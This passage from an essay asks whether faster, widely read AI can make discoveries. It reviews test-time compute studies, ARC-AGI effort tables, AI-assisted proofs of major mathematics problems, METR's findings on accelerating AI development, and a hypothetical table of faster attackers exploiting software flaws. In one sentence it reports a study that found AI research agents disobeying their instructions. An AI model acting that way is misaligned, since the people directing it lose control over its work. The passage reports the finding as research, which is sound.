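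The formula shows how much the bugs varied in difficulty. If the model had the same 15.9 per cent chance of fixing every bug on each attempt, 25 attempts would have fixed nearly 99 per cent of them. Since 250 attempts left 44 per cent unfixed, q must have been well below 1 in 100 for most of those. The share fixed rose from 15.9 to 56 per cent, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. At that rate the model would need over 100,000 attempts to fix every bug, and it would never fix them all if q was zero for some. The benchmark also came with tests that showed which fixes worked, and an engineer with a new bug would have to write those tests first.

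Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared thinking time with model size. They found that the best way to use test-time compute depends on how hard the question is. Choosing the method to suit each question was more than four times as efficient as always generating many answers and keeping the one that scored best. With the same total computation, a small model that thought for longer could beat one 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success. We should expect that condition from the formula, because extra attempts help most when q is small but not tiny.

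*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an even bigger mismatch. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) beat a model with 405 billion. But a second model, trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning, scored the small model's work as it went along. This second model therefore held some of the knowledge that a larger model would have contained.

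### Whether training adds new abilities

If a model can already solve a problem in one of a thousand attempts, training might only help it succeed sooner. Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that this was true of the method behind many reasoning models. In that method, a model tries problems with answers that a computer can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. They found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

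Training can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 1 per cent of attempts and problem B in 0.2 per cent. Training raises the success rate on A to 60 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does far better. With a thousand attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves A and has an 86 per cent chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

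On this account, such training mostly saves thinking time, and a fast enough copy of the original model wouldn't need it. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. That supports the view that knowledge matters most, because the new patterns came from the stronger model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point if the training follows a curriculum. The formula suggests why the order of problems might matter. A model that never solves a hard problem never gets a reward for it, so it learns nothing from trying. If it first learns to solve easier problems, its chance of solving the hard one may rise above zero. AlphaGo Zero had something like a curriculum. Because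 it played against itself, it won about half its games from the beginning, and its opponent improved at the same rate it did.

Yue and colleagues' finding shows that a better score on one attempt is poor evidence that reinforcement learning has added an ability. They compared original models with versions trained with the methods used in 2025, so the finding doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could add one.

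### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

The formula covers only separate attempts. If a single line of reasoning goes wrong, more time may take it further in the wrong direction. Gema and colleagues tested this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, so the researchers wrote tasks meant to induce errors. One kind of question says that you have an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about which varieties they are, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is two, but a model that keeps thinking may try to use the probability. On several of these tasks, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer.

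How well a model uses its time also depends on its training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer, and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning showed no clear benefit from extra reasoning. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps as well as right answers, accuracy rose to 76.5 per cent as reasoning got longer. A version that also learned not to overthink reached 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or about 30 words.

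Newer models can also do worse with more thinking. MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 benchmarks explained*, a blog post from a company that sells AI tools, reports that Claude Opus 5 got its best score on one coding benchmark, about 53 per cent, at medium effort, and that higher settings cost more and scored lower.

Speed need not be harmful, because a fast mind can stop early, but it has to know when to stop. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared ways of using extra computation across eight models and four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best everywhere, but results improved steadily with more computation when the best method was used for each amount.

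### One model at several effort levels

By 2026, companies sold models with a setting for reasoning effort, which made it easy to compare the same model at different levels of effort. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, publishes many such comparisons. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, a solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), with the cost per puzzle where ARC Prize gives one.

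| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 46.0% | – | 56.0% | 61.4% ($0.04) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.2% ($1.68) | 71.7% ($2.39) | 72.1% ($2.74) | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 88.3% | 90.4% |

Opus 4.8 gained more than nine points from spending the first extra 71 cents per puzzle, but less than half a point from the next 35 cents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this pattern as typical, with results "showing asymptotic behavior as thinking time increases", meaning that they level off.

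Opus 5 scored 16 points more than Opus 4.8 with both set to high effort, although a company may use the same label for different amounts of reasoning. For DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models are much cheaper, more effort and newer versions raised scores by about the same amount. Maximum effort scored 15 points more than low effort. ARC Prize's *Results* shows DeepSeek's later Flash models at 72.9 per cent in September and 78.1 per cent in October, up to 17 points above the July model's best score.

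Part of the difference between effort levels is luck. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Opus 5 solved eight at maximum effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed three that it had solved at high effort. If effort made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23 per cent of the time.

Generations of models are easier to compare by price. In late 2025, ARC Prize called it the year of the "refinement loop", in which a program proposes a solution, tests it, and uses the result to improve it. One such loop, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at about $30 per puzzle. By the following July, DeepSeek's model scored higher at four cents per puzzle, because better training and cheaper computation had replaced a very large amount of thinking.

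A method that suits the problem can replace even more. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, designed to keep track of each grid's two-dimensional layout and trained from scratch on puzzles of this kind. It solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles in the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 test. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one H100 chip. The model solved only 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so its advantage didn't carry over well even to a harder test of the same type.

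### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring what a fast mind could do in a world that stays slow. The solver has to play a simple game without being told the rules or the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets only 1 per cent, so trying everything is a bad strategy. Reasoning between actions costs nothing. This is the case Hutter considered in which the agent runs faster but its environment doesn't.

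At first, extra computation achieved almost nothing. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of about $10,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low scores to wrong ideas about the games. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six steps how to turn a container and pour paint from it, but never worked out that it had to turn the container before pouring to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game, which was about combinations of keys, for Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a wall of bricks. With more computation, the models could keep reasoning from a mistaken idea, as Priestley did with phlogiston.

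Later models did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six effort levels in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model can keep only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations when they nearly fill its memory. The costs are for the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
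|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard set-up, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points and made the test cheaper, probably because a player that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. But Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning effort. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did in the standard set-up at maximum effort.

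The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard set-up threw away Sol's earliest observations when its memory filled up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that Sol did much better, with less thinking per move, when it kept its reasoning and condensed old material. Under the standard set-up, it had been using some of its thinking time to repeat earlier reasoning.

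These differences make it easy to exaggerate the progress between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard set-up. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks it is fair for companies to use general-purpose settings that are available to all their customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts that this may make comparisons between companies uneven, and wants companies to report the settings and the cost.

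The gain is still large in a fair comparison. In the standard set-up, Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July and Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Even Astra's worst result, 17.5 per cent, was more than twice Sol's. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent in that set-up and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent.

With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is some evidence against the view that experiments limit the pace of progress, because good thinking replaced many of the trials a person would have made. But the games are small and always respond to an action in the same way, which a laboratory animal does not.

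### Which views the curves favour

The view that speed is enough has good support for problems that a mind already solves some of the time. More attempts fixed more bugs, more search won more games of Hex, and Astra scored over three times as high at maximum effort as at low effort. The view has much less support for problems that a mind never solves, where the largest gains came from new models.

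Those gains fit the view that knowledge matters most about as well as they fit the view that speed leaves the quality of thought unchanged. Companies don't publish everything that changes between models, and Astra may reason better than Sol, or OpenAI may have trained it on more games like these, or both. But Astra also invented a compact notation for keeping track of each game, which helps the defenders of speed because they expect a mind above the threshold to make such tools for itself.

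A fixed model may also level off sooner than a fast person would. Its training stops before the test begins, so it can build on its earlier thinking only by keeping notes or old reasoning. The jump from 62.7 to over 98 per cent at the same effort suggests that keeping them matters a great deal. An emulation with a working human memory could build on its earlier thinking from the start.

The experiments provide the least evidence about problems that need an idea nobody has had yet. The designers of the ARC puzzles knew every answer and deliberately used only basic concepts that nearly everyone has. Hex and bug reports don't require a new concept like Lavoisier's either.

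A better test would use problems that an older model has failed a thousand times and a newer one usually solves. Researchers would let the older model keep its notes and give it 10, 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 times its normal computation, with a reliable way to check its answers. If it caught up with the newer model, speed would have been enough for those problems. If its results did not improve, researchers could give it a textbook on the subject. Success at that point would suggest that it had lacked knowledge. If it still failed, they could give it a one-sentence statement of the key idea, and success would suggest that it had lacked that idea. If that failed too, the fault would probably lie in the quality of its thinking.

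This would be expensive with the largest models but quite cheap with a small one. DeepSeek's July model costs four cents per puzzle, so 10,000 times the usual computation would cost $400 per puzzle, or $48,000 for 120 of them. Finding suitable problems is harder. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas as well as known ones. If the tasks do require new ideas, and a 2026 model solves them after enough extra thinking, that would be evidence against the view that calculation can't supply a missing idea.

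## Have widely read AI systems made discoveries?

Unsolved research problems already do what ARC-AGI-4 is meant to do, because nobody knows the answers. If speed and wide reading were enough to solve them, language models should be good at it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read for eight hours a day for 50 years would read about two billion words, so the training text was as much as about 5,000 such people would read in total.

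In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why systems that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Carl's *Is AI Good for Science* paraphrases Amodei as replying that he wasn't sure, but that scaling would change it. The economist Alex Tabarrok joked that the models had made discoveries but nobody had asked them. By February 2025, when Tabarrok posted the question on Marginal Revolution in *Dwarkesh’s Question*, he was less confident of this, and Patel had told him that nobody had given a good answer.

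AI had made discoveries before then. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) mentions new materials and algorithms, but describes them as essentially computational work on problems people already understood well. Most of those systems learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, so they don't answer Patel's question about what a system could discover from its reading.

Whether a result answers him depends on what people had already published. If one paper contains the answer, the model has only retrieved it. If several papers each contain part of the answer, the model has recombined them, as Swanson did with fish oil. The model has supplied a missing idea only if the answer needs something that no published paper contains, which is hard to establish because nobody can search everything in print.

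### How a piece of DNA gets into many kinds of bacteria

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise, rank and improve them. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question they had already answered in the laboratory, though they hadn't yet published the answer. The question was how certain pieces of DNA come to be in many species of bacteria. These pieces move from one bacterium to another inside protein shells that they make themselves, but they can't make the tails that the shells need to enter a cell. Penadés's team had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that each virus's tails fit different bacteria.

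The co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days. The team had given it background that included their 2023 paper, which reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The top-ranked hypothesis added that they use tails from many kinds of virus and so reach many kinds of bacteria. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. That makes the hypothesis an example of recombination, and a good one because experiments had already confirmed it.

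The case is less impressive as a test of speed. The biologists had chosen a question they knew had an answer, and they had given the system the most important paper. Finding the question among thousands of others, most without an interesting answer, would have been much harder.

Google's system also suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory. This is close to what Patel had in mind. But many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, and very few become treatments.

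### Erdős problems, solved and unsolved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" ones and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's correction that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, even if one has been published.

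That was retrieval, but it was useful because mathematicians in different fields often use different words for the same thing, so a person can search for a result and miss it. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI was more immediately useful for literature searches than for the hardest open problems. A fast reader can therefore find an existing solution for people who didn't know about it, without having any new ideas.

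Within a year, models were solving problems with no known published answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first solution of a fairly famous problem to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

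Companies choose which successes to announce, so results on a fixed list of problems give a better idea of how often models succeed than announcements do. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that, within a fixed budget, AI had solved two (3 per cent) of 68 Erdős problems that mathematicians had not solved. AI might have solved more with a larger budget, as it did with software bugs when it made repeated attempts.

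### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The alternative is a *blowup*, in which the speed given by the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that a blowup can happen. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

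International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens.

A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 740 years without breaks to read all that. But each agent wrote only about 41 tokens a second on average, or seven times the person's reading speed. If writing is a fair measure of thinking, 88 hours gave each agent the equivalent of about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work. Together, the agents therefore had far more throughput than any group of mathematicians, but each agent's serial speed was modest.

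They also started from a good position. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related equations for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it began its own effort after hearing on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems.

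Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used the drafts he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system through training. Even if OpenAI is right, the rumour was valuable because it suggested that a problem unsolved for 90 years was worth a very large amount of computing.

The proof is probably correct. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", though its review will be slow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

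OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper that claims a blowup with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that nobody can fully check the paper until the pair release a file of numerical data.

It is too early to say whether the September proof contains a new idea or only a very long combination of known techniques. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. For now, the proof is good evidence that a great deal of fast work can finish something that people had nearly finished.

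### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a tiny fraction of what the Navier–Stokes effort used.

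OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes this to a sign error, which ruined an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. The company also corrected 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs without a Lean check will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help show what kinds of problem can't be solved by extra thinking.

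Some of the problems were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, it counts against Wolf's claim that models can only answer questions people ask, though it would still matter how many dull questions the model posed for each good one.

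Later in October OpenAI announced another result, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists in a precise sense and has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model proved only that the theory exists. On 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted the proof.

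In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, gives a view that fits the argument for speed very well. The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Bałaban developed in the 1980s. They were extremely complicated, but Witten saw no fundamental obstacle in them and believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He expects the mass gap to take much longer, because there is no comparable work to build on, though he admits that he may turn out to sound foolish. The same model might therefore succeed at the half of a problem that needs more work of a known kind and fail at the half that needs a new idea.

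### The Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence that an AI system has contributed a new idea comes from the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about where a certain function equals zero. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a known estimate. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that solving one will take a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two areas that seemed unrelated.

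On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. One of its ancestors is a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar question about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each solution counts m times, the number of solutions is therefore at most

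D / m.

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, for example, there can be no more than 100 solutions.

Mathematicians can check for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial. The original hypothesis is about whole numbers, which nobody can differentiate in the ordinary way, so there was no obvious equivalent of m. In his note on the proof, Alpöge describes how he and Claude found one. He had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real one. This suggested using a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to X, which means a thousand lifts when X is a million.

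Alpöge expects that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, though he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" The suggestion seems to count as a missing idea, since no source is known to have stated it. But it came up only after a person had seen which two ideas to combine. Someone who thinks all new ideas are recombinations could say that it merely completed the combination. The proof as a whole fits Tao's description of a new connection. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes it as linking the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which are older subjects with large literatures.

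Alpöge's knowledge and Claude's both mattered. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. Claude knew parts of the subject that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

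That report also describes an incomplete proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who took a completely different approach without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the proof credible and sees no major gaps. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years, while the dated steps in Alpöge's note span about 40 days, from 6 October to mid-November. If Masullo's proof holds up, one person could reach the result with enough time, and the main advantage of working with Claude may have been finishing about a hundred times faster. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Alpöge's years of preparation.

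### What a quick check is worth

AI systems have an unusual advantage in mathematics because they can use Lean to check whether their proofs are correct. The table compares how long the largest results took to find and to check.

| Result | Finding a proof | Checking it by computer | Human understanding by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 88 hours | 17 hours to write and check the Lean version | Experts have learned little from it so far |
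| Yang–Mills existence | Written proof ready on 9 September | Lean version finished 37 days later | The five physicists don't claim to understand it fully |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 40 days | Independent groups certified it the day after its release | Explanations run to more than 1,000 pages, and no one has finished an independent review |

The Yang–Mills dates come from an OpenAI statement that *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes.

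Lean can be so strict because a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against a few basic axioms. A bug in the kernel could let a mistake through, so programmers have written separate versions in different languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof and found no errors or hidden assumptions.

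A computer check applies only to the statement someone typed in, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. That is much less work than reading 17 million lines of code. Machines can also help make a proof easier to read. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein is now writing an account of it for people to read. His draft reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright in ordinary mathematical language.

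A reliable check makes repeated attempts far more useful, since a system can easily discard a million wrong proofs. It also gives a model clear rewards to learn from in training. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a comment in which Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

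Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and even working out who had an idea can be difficult. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Claude had those findings, it may have added only a few last steps, or possibly just a clear summary. A complete record of the conversations would show whether the central hypothesis first appeared in Claude's answers or in what the researchers told it. Finding out whether the hypothesis was right would still require experiments with the enzymes.

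AI research should be easier, because its experiments run on computers. In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents therefore couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. They used general-purpose software, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' write-ups.

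The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues read the full records of the agents' work and found recurring kinds of failure, including agents disobeying their instructions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been harder to satisfy because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Newer models might also do better. But the agents could run code and see the results quickly, so slow experiments don't explain the failure. The agents lacked a quick way to check whether those results added up to a convincing answer. Open-ended research often lacks such a check even when every experiment is fast.

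### Hiding the answer

In all these cases it is hard to know how much of the answer the system had already read. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested avoiding this problem by training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The training data would include Riemann's geometry and Le Verrier's report on Mercury's orbit, but not the theory itself. Running the model with more and more test-time compute would show whether it eventually found the theory.

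The texts would have to contain nothing written after the cutoff date. A misdated library scan, or a modern introduction to an old book, could reveal the answer. The questions could reveal it too, since asking whether mass might bend space supplies the idea. The researchers would do better to use only questions that physicists were asking at the time.

There is also much less old text. A group of historians and economists has trained models called Ranke-4B on about 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3, with cut-off dates as early as 1913. They built the models to study how people in the past wrote and thought, so nobody should expect them to make discoveries in physics. If such a model failed to find general relativity, that might be because the model was poor, in which case the failure wouldn't show whether reading and calculation can supply new ideas.

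More recent cut-offs avoid this problem. Researchers could give the Riemann hypothesis again to the version of Claude that Alpöge used, without internet access. They would provide both of his ideas from the simplified problem in some runs, one in others, and none in the rest. If Claude reached the proof without help after enough attempts, his contribution would have mainly saved time. If it succeeded only with both ideas, he probably supplied something that Claude would have been very unlikely to find.

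Researchers at Harvard and MIT tried something similar with data instead of books, training a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where the planets would go next, but when the researchers tested whether it had learned the force behind the motion, it gave formulas that made no physical sense. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* compares this with the difference between Kepler, who described the orbits, and Newton, who explained them. But the training rewarded only predictions, and the model had never read any physics or mathematics, so this is weak evidence about a system that can propose explanations and criticise them.

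A narrower cut-off test worked quite well. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and his colleagues, mostly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used a simple program that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. They trained it on summaries of materials research up to a given year. Then they looked for materials that no summary had yet described as thermoelectric, meaning able to turn heat into electricity, but whose numbers were close to those for the word "thermoelectric". They repeated this for many cut-off years. On average, a material in the program's top 50 was eight times as likely as a random untried material to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years.

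The program couldn't reason, so wide reading alone was enough to find promising combinations that people had overlooked. But it predicted what researchers would later study, which is easier than predicting what will work. People had also worked out what a thermoelectric material was long before the program read about one.

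## What the answer implies for fast AI systems

Nobody has yet run the tests that would show whether extra thinking time can supply a missing idea, but companies and governments already have to decide what to do about fast AI systems. What they should expect from these systems depends on which of the five views is right.

| View | How abruptly abilities rise | Warning signs | What slows the process |
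|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is enough | Very abruptly, once AI can do a researcher's whole job | Each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last | Fewer chips, or enforced waits between generations |
| Speed leaves quality unchanged | In steps, when a better model appears | A new model easily solves problems that the old one failed at every effort level | Limits on training more capable models |
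| Knowledge matters most | Field by field, fastest where there are plenty of records and feedback | AI reaches expert level in work that people learn mainly on the job | Restricting data and access |
| Breakthroughs need missing ideas | Unpredictably, perhaps after years of little change | AI supplies a central idea that no source contains, without hints from a person | Nothing reliable, since nobody can schedule an idea |
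| Experiments and people set the pace | Gradually, except in work that happens inside computers | Laboratories and factories run without people | Slow tests, construction and regulation |

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the rate since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

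The index behind the measurement covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders also can't follow METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the removal by saying that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

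In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. If the guesses were right and the whole company moved only 1.9 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that AI was speeding up about half of the original work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a doubled rate could also be the start of a temporary growth spurt. METR foresaw no serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the investigation.

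### Danger without better thinking

A mind no better than a human's could be dangerous just by finishing first. Suppose a software company finds a flaw in its product and needs two weeks to get a repair to its customers. A skilled human attacker would need 2,000 hours to work out how to exploit the flaw, and so would be far too late. The table shows what happens if the attacker has the same skill but thinks faster.

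| Attacker's speed-up factor (k) | Time needed, without breaks | Time left before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 days | None |
| 10 | 8.3 days | 5.7 days |
| 50 | 40 hours | 12.3 days |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 13.9 days |

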